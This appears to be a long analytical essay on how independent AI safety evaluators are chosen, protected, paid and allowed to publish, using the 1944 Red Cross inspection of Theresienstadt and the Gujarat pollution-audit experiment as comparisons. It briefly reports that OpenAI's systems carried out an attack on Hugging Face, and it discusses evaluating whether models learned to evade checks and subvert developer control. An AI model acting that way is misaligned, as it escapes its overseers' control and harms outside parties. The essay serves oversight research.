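Employees deciding whether to speak to an evaluator will look at what happened to colleagues who did. Around the end of September 2026, less than three weeks after Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

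Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him further details.

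Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter shows that their cases differed. Korbak's concerned METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was going on, and he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang explained that she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. The letter says she reported this to the executive within minutes. Her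 explanation does not involve outside evaluators. All three denied leaking information for a news article about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI disputed their version. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not say publicly which policies the researchers had broken or what information they had shared.

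Outsiders cannot settle this. The researchers' account is detailed enough that OpenAI could contradict it point by point if it were false, and that counts slightly in the researchers' favour. But they have reputations to defend, and a company may have legal reasons to say little about people it has fired. Both sides may also be describing their experience honestly. Rules that seemed clear to OpenAI's investigators afterwards may have been much less clear to an employee answering METR's questions during an emergency.

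The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right. Korbak and colleagues warned that the firings had left their former colleagues afraid and unsure what was allowed. If OpenAI had good grounds, it could reassure the others only by roughly explaining them. Otherwise, an employee who is thinking of telling METR something awkward knows only that the company's main contact for METR lost his job and thinks talking to METR was the reason. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued that the firings showed the dangers of letting companies do so. Koch is a campaigner, but the worry does not depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith.

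The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In November OpenAI announced its embedded assessments, along with protocols that cover attestation and discussions with employees. This partly meets the researchers' request, because an employee on the approved list can now talk to Apollo with much less fear of breaking an unwritten rule, but it is a worse answer for everyone who is not on the list.

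The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. Apollo now complains of something close to the loss of access the researchers feared, though nothing public shows that the dismissals caused it.

### What California law protects

California's SB 53 is the law most directly aimed at employees like these. As passed, it protects frontier developers' staff whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over \$1 billion in damage, in a single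 incident.

The protection has some force, since the company may not forbid such reports by contract or policy. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

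However, SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over them, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. An engineer who tells an outside evaluator such as Apollo or METR about a catastrophic danger is not protected, even if the company invited the evaluator in. The law would probably have done little for Korbak, since his dispute with OpenAI concerned his communications with METR.

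The threshold also excludes most of what evaluators need to hear. An employee might know that a monitoring test is badly designed, that staff skipped a step before a release, or that a model behaves differently from its published description. These are useful leads for an auditor, but few would amount to a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe on their own. The employee would have to decide, without a lawyer present, whether a half-formed concern was serious enough for the law to cover.

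Legislators could add independent evaluators to the list of protected recipients and lower the threshold for what employees may tell them. A company could do much the same without a new law by promising in a contract not to punish employees for answering an embedded evaluator's questions honestly, with narrow exceptions for information such as customers' data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could still discipline anyone who gave secrets to a rival or a newspaper. Evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, so telling them something does not make it public, and the company has less reason to keep it from them.

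## The inspectors: who is sent, what they are asked and what they already know

Witnesses who speak freely are little help if the inspector asks the wrong questions or won't write down the answers. After seeking access to Theresienstadt for twenty-two months, the ICRC sent one of its newest delegates with a report form designed for a different kind of camp.

### Why the ICRC sent Rossel

The German Red Cross first wanted Carl Jacob Burckhardt, a senior ICRC member with a high standing abroad. Burckhardt declined and said someone from the delegation in Germany should go. Roland Marti, who led that delegation, was on holiday in Switzerland, and his more experienced colleagues were away on other missions. That left Rossel, who had about three months' practical experience. Palmieri notes in his article for the ICRC that Rossel had always had a senior colleague beside him on inspections, except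 at three military hospitals.

Palmieri doubts that the ICRC sent a junior delegate only because of staff absences in Berlin. A favourable verdict from Burckhardt would have been a triumph for German propaganda. Marti was reluctant to go because he feared losing his credibility with the German authorities, but if the ICRC sent nobody, the Germans might bar it from other concentration camps. A junior delegate preserved the ICRC's chances of access without lending the visit much prestige, and the ICRC could blame his youth if it went badly. The Swiss historian Jean-Claude Favez likewise argues that the SS was eager to show the ghetto to Burckhardt or someone of similar rank, and that the ICRC worried about legitimising Nazi propaganda.

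It is unclear how much of this was planned. Four days was probably long enough to call Marti back from Switzerland, so his holiday does not fully explain why he stayed there. But with only a few days' notice and few people available, the Red Cross may also have sent whoever was free and found good reasons for it afterwards.

The ICRC's fear of losing access was real and predated the visit. In 1935 Burckhardt had told a meeting that it was "dangerous to occupy oneself" with the concentration camps, because the Nazis would exploit any visit. On 14 October 1942 the ICRC's members considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians and dropped it, partly because they thought it might endanger their work for prisoners of war. That work rested on a treaty and helped a great many people. The ICRC could jeopardize it by offending the German government, while the people in Theresienstadt had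 no comparable leverage over the ICRC.

Choosing a junior delegate also meant that his objections, like his praise, would count for little, a drawback that Palmieri does not dwell on. Burckhardt could have refused to start the tour without private interviews, and the SS would have found it awkward to send him home. A doctor with three months' experience was in a much weaker position to stop the tour and make demands.

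### A form made for prisoners of war

Rossel's form worked well in the prisoner-of-war camps for which the ICRC had designed it. The Geneva Convention of 1929 required states to record the transfers, releases and deaths of the prisoners they held and to pass the information on, and in Geneva the ICRC kept a huge card index of captured soldiers. A delegate could concentrate on beds, soup and medicine because other people were keeping track of where the prisoners went.

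Nobody was doing that for the Jews in Theresienstadt. The form directed Rossel's attention to the living conditions of the people in front of him, which the SS had spent months improving. It gave him no procedure for finding out what had happened to the people who were no longer there.

According to the Israeli historian Livia Rothkirchen, Burckhardt of the ICRC pressed the German Red Cross to visit in 1943 partly to find out whether the ghetto was a final destination or a transit point to camps further east. A year later Rossel called Theresienstadt a final camp in a single sentence, and the form did not require him to say how he knew.

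### What people outside already knew

By the summer of 1944 anyone preparing for the visit could have drawn on a good deal of information:

- In June 1942 the *Daily Telegraph* in London reported that the Germans had murdered 700,000 Polish Jews. That December the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of Europe's Jews.
- In July 1943 Walther Georg Hartmann, who had visited the ghetto for the German Red Cross, described it to the ICRC official André de Pilar. Hartmann's report called conditions "dreadful" and said the prisoners were badly undernourished. De Pilar passed this on to the ICRC and to Gerhart Riegner of the World Jewish Congress.
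- In October 1943 Leo Janowitz, a former member of the ghetto's administration whom the SS had deported to Auschwitz, sent a letter to Fritz Ullmann, who represented the Jewish Agency in Geneva. The Auschwitz authorities allowed it through, with a list of prisoners deported from Theresienstadt.
- On 16 June 1944, a week before the visit, the BBC's European Service reported that the Germans had taken 4,000 Czech Jews from Theresienstadt to Birkenau in September and killed them in gas chambers on 7 March. It added that those deported in December were to die in June.
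- The ICRC's own population figures for the ghetto left about 30,000 people unaccounted for, and information reaching it indicated that the SS had sent them to Auschwitz.

Hartmann's description supports the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's account of the 1943 visit over Palmieri's, in which the German Red Cross found conditions acceptable. Hartmann had belonged to the Nazi Party since 1933, so he had little motive to embarrass the government.

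Some of this may never have reached Rossel. Janowitz's letter went to the Jewish Agency rather than the ICRC, and there is no sign that Rossel heard the BBC broadcast. But the ICRC had received Hartmann's warning eleven months earlier, and the population figures were its own.

Favez describes how the ICRC used those figures. Johannes von Schwarzenberg, an official there, asked Rossel about the missing 30,000 after the visit, and Rossel could not explain them. It was an excellent question, but Rossel needed it before he left for Theresienstadt. The check behind it is simple bookkeeping:

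departures = arrivals − deaths − people still present

An inspector with independent figures for arrivals and deaths needs only a headcount to work out how many people have left. Eppstein would have had to give Rossel a false explanation, which the ICRC could then have compared with what it knew. About 70,000 people had actually been deported. The ICRC's figure was less than half that, but still larger than the ghetto's entire population on the day of the visit. Rossel could also have tried an even simpler test by asking to meet the people on Janowitz's list.

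### Rival explanations of Rossel's report

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum holds that the inspectors were deceived. Farré and Schubert regard the ICRC's choice of such a young and inexperienced inspector as a sign of its indifference to Jewish suffering. Writing again in 2012, Farré found it unclear how much the ICRC cared about getting an accurate report, since it had independent information about the deportations and murders.

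Gerald Steinacher, an American historian of the Red Cross, sees the visit as part of a longer failure. The ICRC treated Nazi racial persecution as an internal German matter and had little leverage to help people whom the Geneva Convention did not protect. It also had to work with the German Red Cross, which in Steinacher's view had in practice become a Nazi medical service. Rothkirchen considers Danish pressure decisive in getting the ICRC to renew its request in November 1943, which suggests that the ICRC's own determination had limits. The accusation of complicity comes mainly from Lanzmann. Palmieri complains that Lanzmann's interview resembles a trial with the audience as jury.

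These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Some concern what Rossel believed and others what his employers cared about, and he could have been naive even if they were indifferent.

Palmieri's claim that both Rossel and the ICRC knew is the main challenge to the usual story. Rossel knew from prisoner-of-war camps that the Allied blockade had made food scarcer, yet at Theresienstadt he saw well-fed people who seemed happy. Palmieri reports that Rossel was sarcastic with his escorts, telling them he was surprised that the ICRC had met so many obstacles when everything was in such good order. On this reading, the rules for a factual report kept him from stating his suspicions, so he conveyed them by repeatedly expressing astonishment.

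The sarcasm could equally have come from a man who believed what he saw. Someone who had just toured a surprisingly pleasant town might well ask why the Germans had made such a fuss about letting him in.

Schwarzenberg's question is a bigger problem for the idea of a coded warning. If Rossel had hidden his doubts in the report to get them past the SS, he could have stated them when his own organisation questioned him. By Favez's account, he had no explanation. Nobody at the ICRC seems to have decoded the message either, because another delegation that visited in April 1945 repeated his errors.

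The evidence that his superiors expected a show is much stronger. They had waited through five postponements, and by Palmieri's account they kept Burckhardt away because they foresaw propaganda. Most likely, then, the institution expected to be shown a façade, while the delegate expected some staging but misjudged what it concealed. His superiors seem to have done little to correct him beforehand.

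### What changes if they knew

If the SS fooled the inspectors, the remedy is to send inspectors who are better trained, more fully briefed and quicker to notice signs of staging, such as fresh paint. Those improvements would achieve much less if the inspectors or their superiors knew about the deception, because the ICRC already had grounds for doubt and kept them out of the report.

Bad news reaches the reader of a report only if the inspector both notices it and is willing to report it:

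P(reader learns) = P(inspector notices) × P(inspector reports it, having noticed)

If an inspector has a 30% chance of noticing a serious problem and a 20% chance of reporting it once they notice it, readers of the report will learn of the problem 6% of the time. Training that raises the chance of noticing to 90% would increase this to 18%, while independence that raises the chance of reporting to 90% would increase it to 27%. Doing both would increase it to 81%. These figures are only illustrative, but raising the smaller chance generally helps more. For a well-informed organisation that fears losing access, that is probably the chance of reporting.

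An inspector who knows about the staging also has choices that a deceived one lacks. The ICRC could have refused to go without private interviews, or it could have sent Rossel and told its readers that he had seen only a prepared route and could not judge whether the SS deported people. That statement would have accused nobody of lying, so the ICRC might still have kept its access to other camps.

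### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that an inspector's incentives affect the findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to be audited every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose about half of the factories for four changes:

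1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so factories could not reward leniency.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system, and its audits were nearly worthless. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit.

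These results allow an estimate of the likelihood ratio from real data. If every violation the auditors reported was genuine, they passed 52 of every 59 offending factories, or 88%. Even if they also passed every clean factory, a pass was only 1.13 times as likely at a clean factory as at an offending one, and it raised the chance that a factory was clean from 41% to 44%. The ratio is almost the same as in the earlier invented example, where a bad site had plenty of time to prepare, but here the auditors' incentives were enough to produce it.

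Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading above the limit as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence cannot explain the difference. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report. Gujarat's pollution regulator drew on these results when it reformed its audits in 2015.

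The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because its evaluations are harder to repeat than chimney measurements, where two engineers who probe the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two AI evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model's reasoning was deceptive, so a biased evaluator has more room to be lenient without anyone being able to prove it.

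### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Independence is a bigger worry than inexperience with OpenAI's assessors. Apollo Research has already worked with the company to test the training it uses to prevent scheming and to study how models behave when they know they are being evaluated. That background should help Apollo's team ask better questions than a newcomer would. But Apollo will also be examining methods it previously studied jointly with OpenAI, and its future research may need OpenAI's cooperation.

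The selection of assessors resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. OpenAI chose the four organisations, and under the terms Transluce published, individual staff also need OpenAI's approval to take part. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but OpenAI could also cite security to reject someone it expects to be difficult. An outside body could do the same screening.

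The payment arrangements look better. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace. But an unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back, and Transluce hopes to return in early 2027. The ICRC was in a similar position when it worried about access to the other camps. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that continues after unflattering findings, but it does not ask companies to guarantee future access. OpenAI could remove much of the pressure by signing the 2027 agreement before it sees the first report.

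Evaluators that depend on a company can still criticise it. METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate while another METR team was starting work inside the company, and Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI during its own pilot. Neither organisation looks captured on this evidence, although readers cannot know what any evaluator chose to leave out.

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an owner who might one day sell to OpenAI has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

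OpenAI has protocols for the pilot on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before they move between an assessor and the company it assessed. A cooling-off period works well against the influence of job offers if it is long enough and covers the senior staff who sign off the conclusions, but it doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being asked back.

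### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Transluce will report the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so it will describe its independence on a form it helped create. New professions often write their own rules, but this makes outside criticism more valuable.

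AEF-1 requires that the company being evaluated not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers equity holdings, for example, and whether anyone worked on the evaluation while also working for the company or a direct competitor.

The most detailed criticism is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), in which the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman traced connections among AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for those companies' inspectors.

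Some people involved in the Forum answered by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and was not reassured. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes several gaps:

- The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator could have left the company last month or be considering a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
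- The rule on control applies to the company under evaluation but not to its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, for instance, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement.
- The standard does not deal with the hope of future access as an influence on current findings.
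- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He also gives an example of the first gap. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still correctly record on its checklist that nobody was working for both. METR did mention the talks in its disclosures, which Bak-Coleman links to. METR deserves credit for telling its readers more than the standard required, but the gap is a weakness in the standard.

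His criticism of the checklist is largely convincing, and most of it would be easy to act on. Few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a ban on recent employees might exclude some of the best. The Forum could avoid this by asking for disclosure, as *PNAS* does, and could quickly add recent jobs, consulting and pending offers to its checklist.

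The argument about shared funders is harder to assess, because an outsider could reasonably distrust the evaluators without any evidence that they softened a finding. METR's own policy includes a suitable test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks the shared funding fails that test. Disclosure only partly solves the problem, since nobody can recuse themselves from their employer's main source of income. Apollo Research is stricter about individuals and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company.

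Several proposals would change how assessors are paid. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with initial funding through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, and objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select.

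A common fund would copy Gujarat's central payment of auditors but not its random assignment of them. If OpenAI could still choose its assessors, they would still want to please it, whoever paid them. Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because a specialist in biological risks cannot replace one in deceptive models. An accrediting body could still choose at random from the two or three qualified candidates for each subject, and have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the first one's work.

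### Starting from a claim

An independent expert can still answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, and might protect AI companies more than people.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to choose better questions. The developer states a claim about safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it and then reports publicly. To do this, the evaluator has to work out what would be different if the claim were false, and then look for that. Rossel's form listed subjects instead of claims, so he could fill in every heading without testing anything.

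The claim at Theresienstadt was that people who entered the ghetto stayed there. If that was false, some past arrivals would be missing, so Rossel, the inspector, needed names and a register. The laundry and the opera were irrelevant. If the SS had refused to produce the register, he could have reported that he could not verify the claim, although his form had no obvious place for that finding.

One of the four claims in Apollo's work at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. If this is false, there should be training tasks in which a model scored better by evading a check. Apollo therefore needs to see the tasks and how OpenAI scored them. No number of good results on the company's final tests would settle the matter. Because Apollo has a specific reason to ask for these records, readers can more easily interpret a refusal to provide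 them.

One weakness of the method is that a developer who writes the claims can choose ones it expects to pass, or word them so narrowly that a true answer reassures people about more than it covers. For instance, "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" does not cover a model that causes damage by carelessly following its instructions. An outside body should therefore be able to add its own claims, preferably drawn from incidents and complaints that the company would rather not discuss. The ICRC's population figures were material of this kind.

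GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of models. As OpenAI describes its four assignments, they deal extensively with alignment and monitoring, but none is mainly about permissions and security controls, even though OpenAI's systems had carried out the Hugging Face attack only months before. Apollo's claim about internal use may touch on these controls, but somebody should test directly whether an OpenAI agent can still reach systems it should not have access to.

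## The report: secrecy, redaction and use as publicity

All three visitors to Theresienstadt promised to keep their reports secret. According to Rothkirchen, part of Rossel's report nevertheless leaked to the World Jewish Congress, which represented Jewish communities internationally. The Congress protested that the report was inaccurate and asked for another ICRC visit. It had good grounds, because Gerhart Riegner, its secretary in Geneva, had received Hartmann's description of the ghetto a year earlier. Some of the people best placed to correct Rossel therefore learned of only part of his claims, through a leak.

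The ICRC refused to make Rossel's impressions public. Roswell McClelland represented the War Refugee Board, an American agency for rescuing victims of the Nazis, in Switzerland. On 15 September 1944 he forwarded the ICRC's message on the subject to another American official. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*, the ICRC thought the Germans might use them for propaganda, and it feared that upsetting the Germans would limit its access to other camps. It also did not want to appear to be doing anything "protective", though it insisted it would keep sending relief to Jews.

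The first two reasons apply to different kinds of report. Germany could have used a favourable report as propaganda, but would hardly have been upset by one. Perhaps the ICRC expected to have to add criticism if it published, or perhaps it wanted to publish nothing and listed every reason it could think of.

The Red Cross was right to worry about propaganda. Keeping the report secret restrained the visitors but did not stop the Germans from advertising the visit. Rossel had given copies of his photographs to the German Foreign Ministry, which used them with the press to claim that Jews lived well under Nazi rule. The ministry did not need his text, because pictures by a Red Cross delegate were more convincing than anything it could have produced itself.

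Publishing Rossel's report on its own would have made things worse, because he was wrong about the deportations. The ICRC could have published it with Schwarzenberg's question about the 30,000 missing people, and readers would have seen what Rossel had failed to find out.

Leo Baeck, a rabbi and one of the ghetto's spiritual leaders, recalled that the visit devastated the prisoners' morale: "We felt forgotten and forsaken."

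### The family camp

Two historians have argued that Rossel's report led to thousands of deaths. Miroslav Kárný witnessed the Beautification, and Otto Dov Kulka had been a prisoner in the family camp at Auschwitz. Both thought the family camp was the labour camp that Himmler had also agreed to let the Red Cross visit. Rossel then reported that nobody left Theresienstadt, which gave the ICRC no reason to ask to see where the deportees had gone. The second visit never took place. On this account, the SS had no further use for the family camp and murdered most of the people still in it on 10–12 July 1944.

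Some of the evidence fits well. The killings began 17 days after Rossel's tour. The SS had also exempted these prisoners from the selection for the gas chambers on arrival, let them wear civilian clothes and made them write reassuring letters, which makes little sense unless it had an outside audience in mind. Conditions were still terrible, and about a quarter of those who arrived in September 1943 died within six months. Of the 17,517 people the SS deported to the family camp, 1,294 survived the war.

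The timing of the murders supports both sides. Prisoners' records carried a code meaning that the SS would kill them six months after they arrived, and it murdered the September arrivals on schedule in March. The December arrivals were due to be killed in June, as the BBC reported before Rossel set out, so his report cannot have been the original reason for killing them. But the SS let them live until July, possibly because it was waiting to see how the visit went. It also killed many of the May arrivals after less than two months, which looks more like closing a camp than keeping to a schedule.

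No surviving document explains why the SS created the family camp, and the Reich Security Main Office's archives burned in 1945. The Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer suggested that the prisoners might have been hostages for negotiations, though the evidence is circumstantial. Other historians doubt that the SS could have shown such emaciated prisoners to a foreigner. Kárný thought the SS could have hidden what Birkenau was. The gas chambers stood a few hundred metres away but were not visible from the family camp.

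The argument is weakest on the report itself. Rossel's text could have triggered the killings only if the SS had learned what was in it, or seen its effect on the ICRC, by early July, and he had promised to keep it secret. But SS officers had spent eight hours with him and could probably tell that he was satisfied, so the tour alone might have been enough to trigger the killings.

The SS probably connected the family camp with the inspections it expected, and a successful visit may well have removed a reason to keep the prisoners alive. It is much less certain that a sceptical report would have saved them. If the ICRC had insisted on a second visit, the SS might have delayed killing them, and a few months could have mattered because the gassings at Auschwitz stopped that November. The SS might also have killed them anyway and shown the ICRC another camp.

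### The propaganda film

The SS had been planning a film about the ghetto since at least December 1943, when it ordered a prisoner to write a script, so the idea did not come from Rossel's visit. Karel Margry, a Dutch historian of the film, argues that the Beautification took priority and that the SS expected filming afterwards to produce better propaganda. Hans Günther, who ran the SS office for Jewish affairs in Prague, paid for the film with money from stolen Jewish property.

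A Czech newsreel company shot the film on eleven days between 16 August and 11 September 1944. Kurt Gerron, a prisoner and well-known German Jewish actor, was nominally the director, but SS officers supervised the scenes, and the newsreel company's head effectively took over halfway through. The SS picked prisoners who were not obviously malnourished, gave them time off work to rehearse, and threatened those who refused to appear. On 28 October the SS deported Gerron to Auschwitz and murdered him there.

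The finished film ran for about 90 minutes, of which roughly 20 survive. Its first eight sequences showed only leisure. Margry thinks historians have exaggerated how much of it was fake, and that it was dishonest mainly because it left out the hunger, the overcrowding, the forced labour and the deportation trains. Rossel's photographs were misleading for much the same reason.

The film failed as propaganda. The Germans had hoped to distribute it in neutral countries but did not finish it until 28 March 1945, when the war was nearly lost. They showed it privately a few times, including to Red Cross delegates that April. The outsiders who saw it already had independent reports about Auschwitz, and there is no sign that it changed their minds. Rossel's snapshots had been ready nine months earlier, at no cost to the Germans.

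### Why secrecy helps the host

The host of a confidential inspection can still tell people that it took place. Someone who hears that neutral inspectors came and raised no alarm will reasonably assume that they found nothing terrible. People with contrary evidence can't point out the report's mistakes because they haven't read it. Fritz Ullmann in Geneva had Janowitz's list of people deported from Theresienstadt, and could have quickly refuted Rossel's remark about a final camp if someone had shown him the report.

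If a company is free to publish an inspector's report and chooses not to, readers may suspect that the report is unflattering. They can't infer this when the inspector keeps every report secret, because good reports go unpublished too.

The ICRC still reports confidentially to the authorities that hold prisoners, because it believes they are more willing to let delegates in and act on criticism if the criticism stays private. But it now reserves the right to publish a whole report if the authorities publish only part of it. That rule removes much of the advantage a host gains by publishing selectively. To cover a case like 1944, it would also have to apply to photographs and public statements about the visit.

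AI companies can gain publicity from an assessment before it produces any findings. NPR reported that on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its pilot, Altman told a conference that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". Transluce had not yet started work. Announcing a pilot is not improper, and some of the assessors published their terms at about the same time. Readers could use those terms to discount the announcement, but people who heard only Altman's remark did not have that information.

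### Who can cut what

Evaluators and AI companies have agreed on quite different rules for publication:

| Arrangement | What the company may do | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Whether Anthropic made redactions or changed the conclusions |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
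| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Read the report in advance, request redaction of non-public information, and bar results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
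| The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal | Redact for a limited time and a few stated purposes | Its methods, findings, access and terms |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions to their review and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. A veto can still influence a reviewer who expects the company to use it. Under the later terms for the embedded METR team, Anthropic has no veto over publishing risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

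Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar the company from redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable. This is their most useful restriction on the company, because without it the company could call almost any embarrassing fact confidential. The ban is hard to enforce, though, since most embarrassing facts about an unreleased model are also confidential. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and monitoring, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo calls its right to explain these limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

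It is less clear what happens if an assessor rejects a requested redaction. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but the agreement entitles OpenAI to ask for cuts. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. All of them are within OpenAI or its foundation, so the published terms give Transluce nobody independent to appeal to.

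Constantin reported that OpenAI's September principles also let a developer fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It works less well for findings about how the company makes decisions. A delay gives managers time to write a new procedure, and the public may then learn of the failure and the fix on the same day, before anyone knows whether the fix works.

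The Forum's proposal differs from the others most in its time limit on redactions. The terms Transluce published set no date on which a redaction lapses. A company has less reason to redact something embarrassing if it knows that readers will eventually see it.

### What METR saw in the private versions

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and keeps a fuller one internally. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions. METR read the internal version for the October review, so it could compare what Anthropic knew with what the public could see.

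Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

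Anthropic may have cut the examples for safety rather than to look better. Detailed cases of failed monitoring could teach attackers how to get around it, and a future model might learn from them too if they ended up in its training data. But whatever the reason, the cuts made the company's monitoring look better to outsiders. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish this when it could have stopped it.

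A second difference, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

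The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have assumed the figure was 1.3. Anthropic could have fixed this by adding the word "slightly", which would have given competitors little help. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

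The November assessment depended even more on material that readers could not see, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Readers lose little by relying on a competent evaluator's summary when the evidence is clear, but when experts could reasonably interpret it differently, redaction keeps readers from hearing from those who would have disagreed with METR.

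Redactions do not always make a company look better. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report with METR in March, and METR described the redactions planned for the public version. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places.

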